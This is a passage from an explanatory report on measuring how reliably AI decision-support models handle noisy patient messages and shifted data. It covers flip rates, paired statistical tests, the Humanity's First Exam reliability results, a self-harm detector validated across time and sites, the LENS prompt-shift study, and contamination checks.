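| All-variants-correct accuracy, for k noisy variants | (1/n) Σ [vᵢ₁ = yᵢ] × … × [vᵢₖ = yᵢ] |

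Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 cases in which the model answers yes or no on whether to make an emergency referral. When the clinic reruns the clean messages, 60 answers change, so the resampling baseline is 6%. When it runs the messages with typing errors, 130 answers change, so the flip rate is 13%, or 7 points above baseline. An MIT study of treatment recommendations also used a resampling baseline.

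With only two possible answers, every flip turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. If 65 of the 130 flips go each way, accuracy does not change. A report that gave only the accuracy drop would show no effect, although for 65 patients the model answered the clean message correctly and the noisy one wrongly. The model would probably have made some of those 65 errors on a rerun of the clean message too.

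Similar totals can hide changes in individual verdicts, even without noise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Anthropic's Opus 5 on 18 items that contained a flaw. The total was 9 on the first run and 8 on the second, but 7 of the 18 verdicts changed. On another group of 20 items, all the verdicts stayed the same. The baseline therefore has to come from the same cases as the noise test.

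The direction of a flip matters because a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary referral. For a clinic, the increase in harmful flips due to noise is therefore more useful than the overall flip rate. Suppose 200 of the clinic's 1,000 patients need referral, and the model withdraws the referral for 30 of them when their messages contain noise. The harmful-direction flip rate is 15%. If the model also withdraws 10 of the 200 referrals, or 5%, when the clean messages are rerun, noise adds 10 percentage points.

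The flip rate above baseline is not the share of cases that noise affects. Suppose a model recommends referral with probability p for a clean message and q for the noisy one. If the runs are independent, the expected difference between the flip rate and the baseline for that message is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.5, this is zero for any q. The noise could stop the model from ever referring that patient without raising the flip rate above the baseline. To catch such cases, testers can run each version perhaps ten times and compare how often the model recommends referral.

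Temperature is the setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to make the answers less random, because this changes the model's behavior and can bias the result. The exception is when the tester wants to study the lower setting.

### Telling an effect from chance

McNemar's test checks whether an accuracy drop could be due to chance. It uses only the cases in which the model gets exactly one of the two versions right. Let b be the number of cases in which it gets only the clean version right, and c the number in which it gets only the noisy version right. If noise has no effect on accuracy, each of these cases is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that b + c coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the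 one observed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this version to compare two models on Yiddish.

In the clinic's example, b and c are both 65, so there is no sign of an accuracy drop. If b were 80 and c were 50, accuracy would fall by 3 points, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The 95% margin on the drop would be about plus or minus 2.2 points. Without pairing, a fall from 85% to 82% would have a margin of more than 3 points, so the clinic could not rule out chance.

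Testers can use the same method for the flip rate by counting the cases that changed only with noise and the cases that changed only on the rerun. Even if the clinic's two groups do not overlap, a split of 130 to 60 would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The noise clearly changes the model's answers, even though it leaves accuracy the same. McNemar's test also works for other paired yes-or-no outcomes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) applies it to whether all annotators, or all models, agree on a clinical case before and after a change to the text.

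A paired bootstrap is more flexible because it works for any measure in the table, including all-variants-correct accuracy. A program draws n cases at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and keeps each case's clean and noisy answers together. It recalculates the measure, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

If several variants come from one message, the program must resample whole messages, because ten misspelled versions of one message do not count as ten independent patients. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about three times as large on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also runs its comparison on two samples from the same model.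 Since there is no true difference between them, a "significant" result would indicate a fault in the method.

The number of cases needed depends on how often answers change. Miller gives a general formula for comparing two models. For one run of each version and answers that are simply right or wrong, it reduces approximately to

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the share of cases that go from right to wrong or the reverse, and δ is the accuracy drop the tester wants to detect. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real drop of that size. If d is 13%, as in the clinic's example, detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 1,130 cases, and a drop of 1 point takes about 10,200. With 100 cases, the number Zhu and colleagues used in several experiments, only drops of about 10 points would be reliably detectable at that value of d.

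Running each case several times helps if new cases are expensive. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs add little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Testing many models and kinds of noise also makes false positives more likely. If 20 independent comparisons have no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 64%. To limit this risk, Holm's method sorts the m results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no effect. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library, applies this or a less strict alternative to every comparison,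 so users can't correct for only the comparisons they want to report.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change what a study supports. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of six models and two noise levels, but only two of the drops remained significant after Holm's correction. The consistent drops suggest that noise does lower accuracy, though the 12 results are not independent because all the models answered the same questions. The evidence that noise affects any particular model is much weaker.

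### Getting every variant right

Patients describe the same problem in different ways, so a clinic may want to know how often the model handles all of them correctly. Suppose a model gets each of five variants right 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all five right is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. Independence is unrealistic because the variants share the same facts. A model that misunderstands a rare symptom will probably misjudge every message that mentions it, while an obvious emergency may survive any typing error. If all the errors fell on the same 3% of cases, the model would get all five variants right in 97% of cases. If no two errors ever fell on the same case, the figure would be 85%. The independent estimate is therefore close to the worst possible result, and testers have to measure the real one.

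*Humanity's First Exam* provides such a measurement for current models. Kelly and colleagues arranged its 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers.

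OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and got full credit for 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have got full credit for only about 70%. Its errors were concentrated in a few families, so users are better off than they would expect from the single-try score, provided someone can identify the kinds of question it gets wrong.

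Other models were less consistent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got full credit for 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models for 18.6%. The top five models all solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

These figures don't predict the effect of typing errors. The variants change wording, objects or layout, and mistakes in interpreting images caused 73% of the wrong answers. Only 57 of the 136 families consist of text alone, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The figures also don't prove that people are more reliable. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, but a fair comparison would require the same people to answer every variant four times.

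Faghih and colleagues compared 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within 3 points of each other. In 24% of the pairs, the more accurate model was reliable on fewer questions.

### What can make a result misleading

The easiest mistake is to use an unrealistic error rate. The heaviest level in the MulTypo study put errors in 70% of words, while likely typing errors made up about 1% of the words in the Brazilian hospital notes. High rates help testers find the point at which a model fails, but they should report those results separately from results at the measured rate.

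A test should copy the spread of error rates across messages as well as the average, as KaziText does. If the average is 5%, every message might have errors in 5% of its words, which most models will probably cope with. But nine messages in ten might instead be clean while the tenth has errors in half its words, and the model may fail on that tenth message. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy can hold up at low error rates and then fall steeply, so the worst messages may account for most of the harm.

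Variants that change the meaning are a more serious problem, because the test then counts correct answers as failures. In French, leaving out the apostrophe turns "d'eux" (of them) into "deux" (two). *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* excludes such known collisions and protects numbers. Two language models also screened all 4,200 sets of texts, and three people reviewed a random 5% and every set that either model had flagged. The researchers replaced four sets.

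Small effects need an especially careful check. If reviewers examine 210 random variants and find no faults, up to about 1.4% of all the variants could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. In that study, accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points at the heavier noise level. The screening makes that many faulty variants unlikely, but with a weaker check, faulty variants alone could cause a loss of that size.

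Protecting numbers from noise leaves some of the most dangerous errors out of the test, such as "22 hours" for "2 hours". A clinic should test those errors separately, and clinicians need to decide how the model should respond to each altered message, which may be by asking the patient.

Mistakes are harder to find when the same language model writes the variants and judges them. If it misses a change in meaning when rewriting a message, it will probably miss it again when judging the result. It may also produce only errors that it can easily interpret, which would make similar models look robust. Using a different model as judge helps, but models from the same company may share weaknesses. The French study used Google's Gemini as one of its two screeners and tested Google's Gemma, so the human audit was an important safeguard.

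A simple program can score multiple-choice answers. A model that grades free text may give the same answer different grades. Testers should have it grade the clean reruns as well, without indicating which version of the input each answer came from. The resampling baseline will then include inconsistency in the grading.

Public benchmarks can also mislead if the model saw the clean questions and answers during training. It may recall the answer to the clean version but have to work out the noisy one, so its accuracy drop would partly measure lost recall. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, and a clinic can avoid the problem by writing new cases or using messages it has never published.

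## How to build a test set from real shifts in time, place and users

A noise test changes only what the tester thinks to change. When a clinic opens a second site, the messages there may contain different misspellings, but they may also be longer, describe different illnesses and come through a different form. To test a model on all of these changes together, testers can hold out every real, unaltered case from a later date, another site, another region or another group of users, and score the model on those cases separately.

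Held-out cases have no matching clean version, so paired measures such as the flip rate don't apply. The tester has to compare averages over two different sets of cases, and the averages can differ because one set is harder or because different people labeled it. A good design rules out as many such explanations as possible.

### The reference set and the split

Suppose the clinic approved its model after testing it on messages the main site received in 2025. Those messages are the reference set, and the clinic could hold out data in several ways.

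| Split by | Held-out messages | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Main site, 2026 | Whether performance has changed since approval |
| Site | Second site, 2025 | Whether the approval carries over to the second site |
| Region | Rural patients, 2025 | Whether the model works as well outside the city |
| User group | Second-language writers, 2025 | Whether it works as well for them |

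Changing one factor at a time helps show what caused a drop in performance. If the second site's messages came from 2026, the clinic could not tell whether the place or the year caused the drop. The held-out set should also keep its worst cases. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting collection whose makers throw out illegible characters, so the sample no longer matches what people write.

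*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with splits of this kind, including splits by hospital, camera, country and user. In some datasets, the model is tested on hospitals or people absent from its training data. A model that detected tumors in tissue images was 93.2% accurate at the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% accurate at a new one. In other datasets, the same groups appear in training and testing but in different proportions, and the researchers report the result for the group on which the model performs worst.

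One dataset combines the two situations. Researchers trained a small language model to predict star ratings from the reviews of 5,008 people, then tested it on other reviewers. Its average accuracy was 71.9%, but it was 53.8% or lower for the tenth of reviewers with the least accurate predictions. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each person wrote a limited number of reviews.

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets in *WILDS* because performance dropped under the shift. They also describe real shifts that did little harm, such as a change of users or dates in Yelp reviews. *WILDS* is therefore good evidence that a new hospital or user group can cause a large drop, but a clinic can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

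Held-out tests also need many cases because their messages can't be paired. The clinic would need roughly 680 messages in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. If emergencies are rare, the clinic should include extra ones, as with urgent calls.

### Fresh labels

Old and new labels may follow different rules. If nurses decided the right response to the 2025 messages and doctors decided it for the 2026 messages, a change in the model's score could reflect disagreement between nurses and doctors. The safest approach is to have the same people label both sets, in mixed order, without knowing which set a message came from.

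Building a test set from real shifts takes a lot of care. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues recreated SQuAD, a popular test in which a model answers questions by picking words from a Wikipedia passage. They took new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews, matched their lengths to the original passages, and hired people to write questions and answers with the original instructions, interface and pay rate. They then tested more than 100 existing models on the new test sets.

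On the new Wikipedia passages, the models' F1 scores differed from their original scores by an average of only 1.5 points. The new labeling therefore had little effect on the scores, and years of competition on the same test had not inflated the published scores much. The other three sets differed mainly in where the text came from, so a larger drop on them should be due to the text.

### Harder cases and unfamiliar cases

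Even with consistent labels, a model might score lower on Reddit posts because they are harder to understand, rather than because they are unfamiliar. To check this, Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practicing on 500 others. The table shows how many F1 points models and people lost when the source changed.

| New source | Models | People | Difference |
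|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 |

If the drop in human scores measures how much harder the Reddit text is, difficulty explains only about a fifth of the drop in the models' scores. This estimate is rough because people and models can find different things hard, and the people tested were researchers who knew the test well. The models are also long outdated. Still, without the human scores, readers could have blamed the models' whole drop on harder text.

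Where human performance is hard to measure, developers can train a second model on data from the new source and test both models on the same new cases. Koh and colleagues show why this comparison is useful with software that counts heads of wheat in photographs. Plants grow closer together in some regions, which makes counting harder for any model. A model trained without images from the test regions scored 49.6%. When the researchers replaced part of its training data with images from those regions, it scored 63.3% on the same kind of test images. Dense planting can't explain the 13.7-point gap, because it made counting harder in both tests.

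A clinic that buys access to a commercial model usually can't train a second one. It can still have clinicians answer a sample of messages from both sites, as Miller and colleagues did. If the clinicians disagree with each other more often about the second site's messages, those messages are probably harder.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to split a drop into parts that call for different remedies. Let P be the old data, Q the new data, and S a set of cases of the kinds common to both. R_P(x) is the model's expected error on a case x under the old relation between cases and correct answers, and R_Q(x) is its expected error under the new one. The rise in error is then

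E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E means the average over the cases in the set named beside it. To find the shared cases, they train a small classifier to guess whether a case is old or new. Cases that it can't confidently assign to either side count as shared, and the method gives them more weight.

In an invented example, the model's error rate is 6% at the clinic's main site and 18% at the second site. On the kinds of message that both sites receive, the error rate is 8% when measured against the main site's correct answers and 11% against the second site's.

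| Part of the rise | Points | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar but hard messages | 8 − 6 = 2 | Give such messages more weight in training |
| Similar messages now need different responses | 11 − 8 = 3 | Label new data, or give the model the missing information |
| Kinds of message that were rare or absent before | 18 − 11 = 7 | Collect and label these messages |

The second row could arise if the new site has no ECG machine, so a message that the main site would handle itself needs a referral. More training on unusual wording would not fix that. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and last rows is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how one defines the shared cases. The method also needs a numerical description of each message, and a poor description could omit the difference that matters.

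Because all three parts are averages, they can hide a small group that fares much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for such groups. The tester sets a minimum group size and a minimum decline beforehand so that the search doesn't report trivial differences.

### Choosing between models with equal scores

A shifted test set can also help a developer choose among models that score equally well on ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may fail after a shift. Sometimes a misleading clue predicts the right answer in the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and an image model learned to rely on the ink. Any model trained to score well on those images will tend to rely on it too, so the developer needs different data.

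In other cases, the training data allow several solutions that score equally well, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and it is why their models scored equally well on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests. The developer can train several copies and keep one that does well on the shifted data, which may not reduce accuracy on ordinary tests. If all the copies fail in the same way, the training data are the more likely cause.

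When a developer picks the copy of a model that scores best on a test set, that score looks too good, since part of the copy's lead may be luck. The developer therefore needs another shifted set for the final result. In the wildlife part of *WILDS*, for instance, the photographs for training, model selection and final testing all come from different cameras.

A model that scores higher on ordinary data can score lower on shifted data. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOSS, a benchmark of 20 text datasets covering five tasks. Scores on ordinary and shifted data usually rose together. But among models trained to detect toxic comments, those with better ordinary scores did worse on comments written to mislead them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models had come to rely more on superficial clues. They also tested five established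 methods for making models more robust, and none helped consistently.

### A self-harm detector four years later and 150 km away

*Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these principles to decision support. It tests software that reads nurses' triage notes in emergency departments and flags patients who have harmed themselves. Health authorities need to count these cases, and diagnosis codes miss most of them. The software supports a monitoring system in the Australian state of Victoria.

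The detector uses an ensemble of decision trees rather than a language model. It first corrects misspellings and expands abbreviations with fixed lists, then counts words and phrases of up to three words, giving more weight to those that occur in few notes. The trees estimate the probability of self-harm from 1,931 of these weighted counts. The developers used notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital from 2012 to 2017 and kept a fifth of them for an ordinary test. They then applied the unchanged system to the same hospital's notes from the next four years, and to ten years of notes from a regional hospital about 150 km from Melbourne.

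Suicide-prevention specialists and trained researchers labeled all the notes using the same definitions, and they could see only the text of each note. In earlier work, the annotators' agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| | Ordinary test | Same hospital, 2018–2021 | Regional hospital, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 79,823 | 329,655 | 316,877 |
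| PR AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ROC AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Precision is the share of flagged notes that describe self-harm, and recall is the share of self-harm notes that the system flags. Both depend on the probability threshold for flagging a note. PR AUC summarizes them over all thresholds. A perfect system scores 1, while random guessing would score about 0.014 at the Melbourne hospital, where 1.4% of notes describe self-harm.

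The last row shows that ROC AUC can be misleading. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen self-harm note a higher probability than a randomly chosen other note. It stayed at 0.99 everywhere because nearly all the other notes are easy to rule out, so a hospital that looked only at this figure would wrongly conclude that the system had transferred perfectly.

Self-harm notes made up 1.7% of the regional hospital's total, or about 5,400. At the published rates, the system missed around 1,450 of them and wrongly flagged around 1,600 others. Because these errors nearly cancel out, the ten-year count would be only about 3% too high. But a nearly correct count does not help a patient whose note the system missed, and Rozova and colleagues say the system is not accurate enough for clinical use.

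The detector's performance also changed within the ten years, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers scored it by quarter, precision at the regional hospital fell in early 2017 and recovered in early 2019, around the time the hospital introduced a new information system. Recall declined again from the second half of 2020. False alarms and misses therefore didn't always cancel out, and a health authority could mistake a change in the detector's errors for a change in self-harm.

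Spelling differences were not the main reason for the regional decline. After correction, about three quarters of the distinct words in both the later Melbourne notes and the regional notes matched the system's vocabulary. The regional notes were about twice as long and mentioned medication more often, which suggests that self-poisoning was more common among the regional patients. A noise test could not have revealed this difference, because it concerns what had happened to the patients.

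Misspellings still caused some errors. One note contained "polupharmacy" and "agtiated", for "polypharmacy" (the use of several drugs) and "agitated". Neither misspelling was on the correction list, so the detector missed both clues and gave a self-harm probability of 0.1%. During development, the detector had a PR AUC of 0.85 with the correction step and 0.81 without it.

To see whether local data would help, the researchers trained a new model on the regional hospital's notes alone. Using notes from 2012 to 2017, it reached 0.85 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. This same-source comparison suggests that the regional notes are not much harder in themselves, although it covers only six years, while the score of 0.78 covers all ten. Adding the same notes to the Melbourne training data gave only 0.81.

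Labeling takes a lot of time. Rozova and colleagues put the labeling time for six years of regional data at 6,320 hours. At their stated rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, however, that would cover about 316,000 notes, nearly the full ten years. Six years at the hospital's average volume would take about 3,800 hours, still roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

The 95% interval for PR AUC at the regional hospital is narrow, from 0.77 to 0.79, but it applies only to that hospital. More notes from the same place would narrow it further without showing how the detector would perform at a third hospital. Researchers need notes from more hospitals to estimate that, even if each hospital supplies fewer.

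### LENS: real chatbot prompts over time, between users and across regions

The detector uses a fixed list of words. Language models might handle new users better because they were trained on far more text. Seegmiller and Preum tested this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), using a framework called LENS. They took about 479,000 opening prompts in English, with the replies, from WildChat, a collection of real messages people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024.

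The researchers built 192 settings, each of which pairs training prompts from one source with test prompts from another. The test prompts came from a later period in 64 settings, a different user group in 56, and a different place in 72, such as Tokyo instead of California. The researchers grouped users by when each first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. The settings used 27 training sets. Fine-tuning three open models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set gave 81 models.

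For comparison, they trained another model, called the oracle, on separate prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts in each setting, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or whether they tied.

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how much the prompts had changed, mainly with a score called MAUVE. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A program groups similar prompts into clusters and calculates the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. If P and Q are these shares for the training and test prompts, MAUVE compares both with a mixture

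R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

for many values of λ between 0 and 1. The distance from P to the mixture is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P ‖ R_λ) = Σₖ P(k) log [P(k) / R_λ(k)]

summed over all clusters k, and the distance from Q has the same form. Plotting the two distances against each other, on a scale where 1 means no distance, gives a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The score is 1 if both collections have the same shares in every cluster. If everyone in one city asked about cooking and everyone in another about software, it would be close to 0.

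| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The paper reports an average "loss" of 73%. This is the share of head-to-head comparisons that models lost to a model trained on data from the new source, not a fall in accuracy. GPT-4o may have chosen the better of two good answers or the less bad of two poor ones, so the figure does not measure how many answers would have misled a user.

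The average also combines very different results. In the time settings, the older models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, a fairly small disadvantage that tended to grow with the delay. Models trained on a different user group or region almost never won. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the oracle in the time settings was trained on all prompts up to the test period, including the older model's training data, while the other settings compared models trained on data from separate groups.

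Prompt similarity, as measured by MAUVE, does not explain the contrast. Prompts were more similar across user groups than across time periods, but the loss rate was about twice as high. Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average over time, yet the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's. Within each kind of shift, a lower MAUVE score often went with more losses, so a clinic may be able to use it as an alarm, but not to measure how much worse a model has become.

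The near-total defeats are surprising because both models started from the same base model and were trained on the same kind of replies. Heavy users often sent slight variations of one template, so the oracle may have been trained on near copies of the test prompts, which could explain the result. Seegmiller and Preum give a random baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. Training two models on separate random samples from one source and counting how often each wins would provide one.

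Their results apply most directly to an organization that fine-tunes a fairly small model on its own users' messages and then opens it to other people. They apply less to much larger models trained on requests from all over the world. Within the range tested, though, larger models did no better. Between user groups, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of comparisons and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 85%.

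### Can any text be out of distribution for a language model?

LENS treats prompts from Tokyo as out of distribution for a model fine-tuned on prompts from California, but the base model's vast training data probably included plenty of writing from Tokyo. Outsiders can't check the training data of most commercial models. Suresh and colleagues avoided this problem with their small TinyStories model, but that model isn't suitable for triaging patients.

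In a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, a small model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 on Amazon reviews and between 47.4 and 75.2 on three other opinion datasets. GPT-3.5-turbo, given only instructions, scored 85.6 on the Amazon reviews and between 68.3 and 77.0 on the others. Its scores may have dropped less because it handled new material better, or because its training data included the public test sets. Yuan and colleagues concede that it is unclear which datasets are out of distribution for such models, and consider a shift in time the only confirmed distribution shift.

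*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes, but does not show, that its benchmarks are out of distribution for the models it tests. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) finds that 14 commonly used splits may no longer be a good test, since fine-tuned models do about as well on the supposedly unfamiliar half as on the familiar one. A small gap between the halves may therefore mean that a model is familiar with both rather than that it is robust.

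The simplest approach is to define "out-of-distribution" relative to a known reference set, such as the fine-tuning data or the cases on which a hospital validated the system. This suits decision support, because a hospital mainly needs to know whether its earlier test results still hold. The definition is less useful for science, because good results on a second hospital's notes show that performance carried over, but not whether the model generalized or had already been trained on similar notes. That difference matters for decision support too when something new appears, such as an unknown disease.

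Another reply is to use text newer than the model. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their training data ended than on the full set of cases, and the largest drop was 3.99%. The full set includes the newer cases, so a comparison with only the older ones would show somewhat larger gaps. *LiveClin* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older clinical cases and nearly 10 points less on cases after its cutoff.

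Both benchmark papers attribute such drops to a mixture of memorization and outdated knowledge, since models may have memorized older cases and may lack recent medical knowledge. A hospital can fill a knowledge gap by supplying a new guideline in the prompt, but memorization means that the old score was inflated. Newer cases may also be harder. The shared drop across 32 models doesn't rule this out, because they all answered the same questions.

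New documents can also be easier. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) found no drop in accuracy on 27 news documents from after the models' cutoffs, but these were mostly uniform articles from large outlets, which make facts easier to extract. *Test of Time* (2025) found no consistent drop after the cutoff on mathematics and physics questions from a 26-month period. A recent date makes it unlikely that the model saw that exact text, but the content may be old, as when a triage note from this morning describes a sprained ankle in the same words as thousands of earlier notes.

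When training data are open, testers can also look for memorization directly by searching the data for the test cases. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images, estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have training data that overlap with one of its test sets by no more than 5%. Testers can't do this search when a company keeps its training data secret, and low overlap in one group of models is only indirect evidence about another.

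Testers can check a closed model for memorization by comparing its scores on public and private cases. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical consultations, published 30% of its cases and withheld the rest. Its developers deliberately contaminated two systems to see what memorization would look like. They gave one the published cases and recommended answers in its prompt, and fine-tuned the other on them. Both systems did almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

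A model that scores about as well on the private cases as on the published ones has probably not memorized the published answers. But both sets of cases come from the same source, so the private ones may still be familiar to the model in style or content. A hospital still has to test the model on patients unlike those in the benchmark to learn how it handles them.

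## Typing errors and writing style in patient messages

Researchers have run several paired tests on medical text, and their main results conflict. A team at MIT found that typing errors change what models advise patients to do, but a team at Rutgers University found that models mostly handle misspelled medical text well, even at much higher error rates. Much of the conflict arises because the two teams measured different outcomes.

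### Nine changes to the same messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model specialized for medicine. Some of the patient messages were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The rest came from OncQA, a dataset about invented cancer patients, for whom GPT-4 wrote record summaries. The models replied in free text, and Llama-3-8B, the smaller Llama, then extracted the answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come to a clinic or emergency department, and whether they need a test, referral or other medical resource.

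The team changed each message in nine ways. Simple programs added typing errors or stray spaces, converted the text to capitals or lowercase, or turned periods into exclamation points. Llama-3-8B swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound unsure ("I think", "maybe"), or made the language more colorful ("Oh god", "really").

The typing error program inserted or replaced a letter at 3% of the character positions. In the published example, "the past few days" becomes "the pastV feWw days", and four of the 30 words (13%) contain an error, compared with about 1% of words in the Brazilian hospital notes. Few people also type a stray capital in the middle of a word. The test therefore measures the effect of fairly heavy synthetic noise.

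Each model answered every version three times. The team measured how often repeat answers to the unchanged messages differed, and subtracted this resampling baseline from the flip rates. The table gives some of the results in percentage points above the baseline, averaged over the four models. "Reduced care" means that the model newly advised managing at home, or no longer advised a visit.

| Change | Flips, managing at home | Reduced care, managing at home | Reduced care, clinic visit |
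|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.01 ± 3.18 | 0.96 ± 2.64 | 1.90 ± 1.70 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 ± 2.76 | 3.55 ± 2.74 | 3.95 ± 1.82 |
| All lowercase | 5.97 ± 2.40 | 5.16 ± 2.08 | 3.85 ± 1.41 |
| Unsure tone | 9.78 ± 3.87 | 3.01 ± 1.92 | 2.36 ± 1.31 |
| Colorful tone | 12.93 ± 4.70 | 6.52 ± 2.15 | 3.77 ± 1.42 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 ± 3.05 | 5.15 ± 2.01 | 4.07 ± 1.45 |

Typing errors clearly made the advice on managing at home less consistent. The measured shift toward less care in that advice, 0.96 ± 2.64, is compatible with no effect. For advice on clinic visits, the effect on reduced care was small but significant.

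Some of the reduced care was justified, so the team also counted the cases in which clinicians' answers showed that the patient did need care. Typing errors increased wrong advice to manage at home by 1.79 ± 1.59 percentage points. Clinicians' answers existed for only 80% of the OncQA cases and 60% of the Reddit cases. If those shares apply to the final set, about 137 cases had answers, and the increase amounts to two or three patients per run.

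Readers can't safely subtract one column of the table from another. Swapping the patient's gender raised the rate of flips on the clinic visit question by only 1.73 points but raised the rate of reduced care by 4.07 points. Either flips toward more care became rarer, or the two rates have different denominators.

Overall accuracy on the written messages did not change, even though the models wrongly told more patients to stay at home.

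### Problems with the case counts and the annotator

The study's case counts are inconsistent. After removing cases that depend on the patient's sex, the team had 61 OncQA cases and 147 Reddit posts, a total of 208, but the description of the experiment gives 225. The stated total of 6,750 answers per model matches 225 cases, each with 10 versions run 3 times, while 208 cases would give 6,240. The paper also gives both 1,333 and 1,300 as the number of cases in a second experiment. The differences are too small to change the main percentages much, but readers can't tell exactly which cases the team used.

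Llama-3-8B wrote four of the nine changes, extracted the answers and was one of the models under test. Gourabathina and colleagues say they checked the extracted answers by hand, which makes a large extraction error unlikely. The changes in tone are harder to defend as neutral than typing errors and extra spaces, which don't change the evidence a patient gives. A patient who says they "maybe" have a rash gives weaker evidence than one who says they have a rash, so a doctor might reasonably respond differently.

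The team also ran the models at temperature 0, where answers should barely vary, but this check is impossible to interpret because the text and the table conflict. In the text, the team assumes that the clean messages would show no flips and reports an average flip rate of 24% across the changes. The accompanying table lists 24% for the clean messages themselves and 24.8% for typing errors on the question about managing at home. If the table is right, typing errors added less than one percentage point, whereas the text implies that the changes had a large effect.

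### A seven-point fall in diagnostic accuracy

In the second experiment, the same models had to name the disease in cases taken mostly from US medical licensing questions, with some from dermatology. The models received each case in one of four forms: the original description, a conversation with one question, a longer conversation, or a summary of the longer conversation. GPT-4 played the patient in the conversations.

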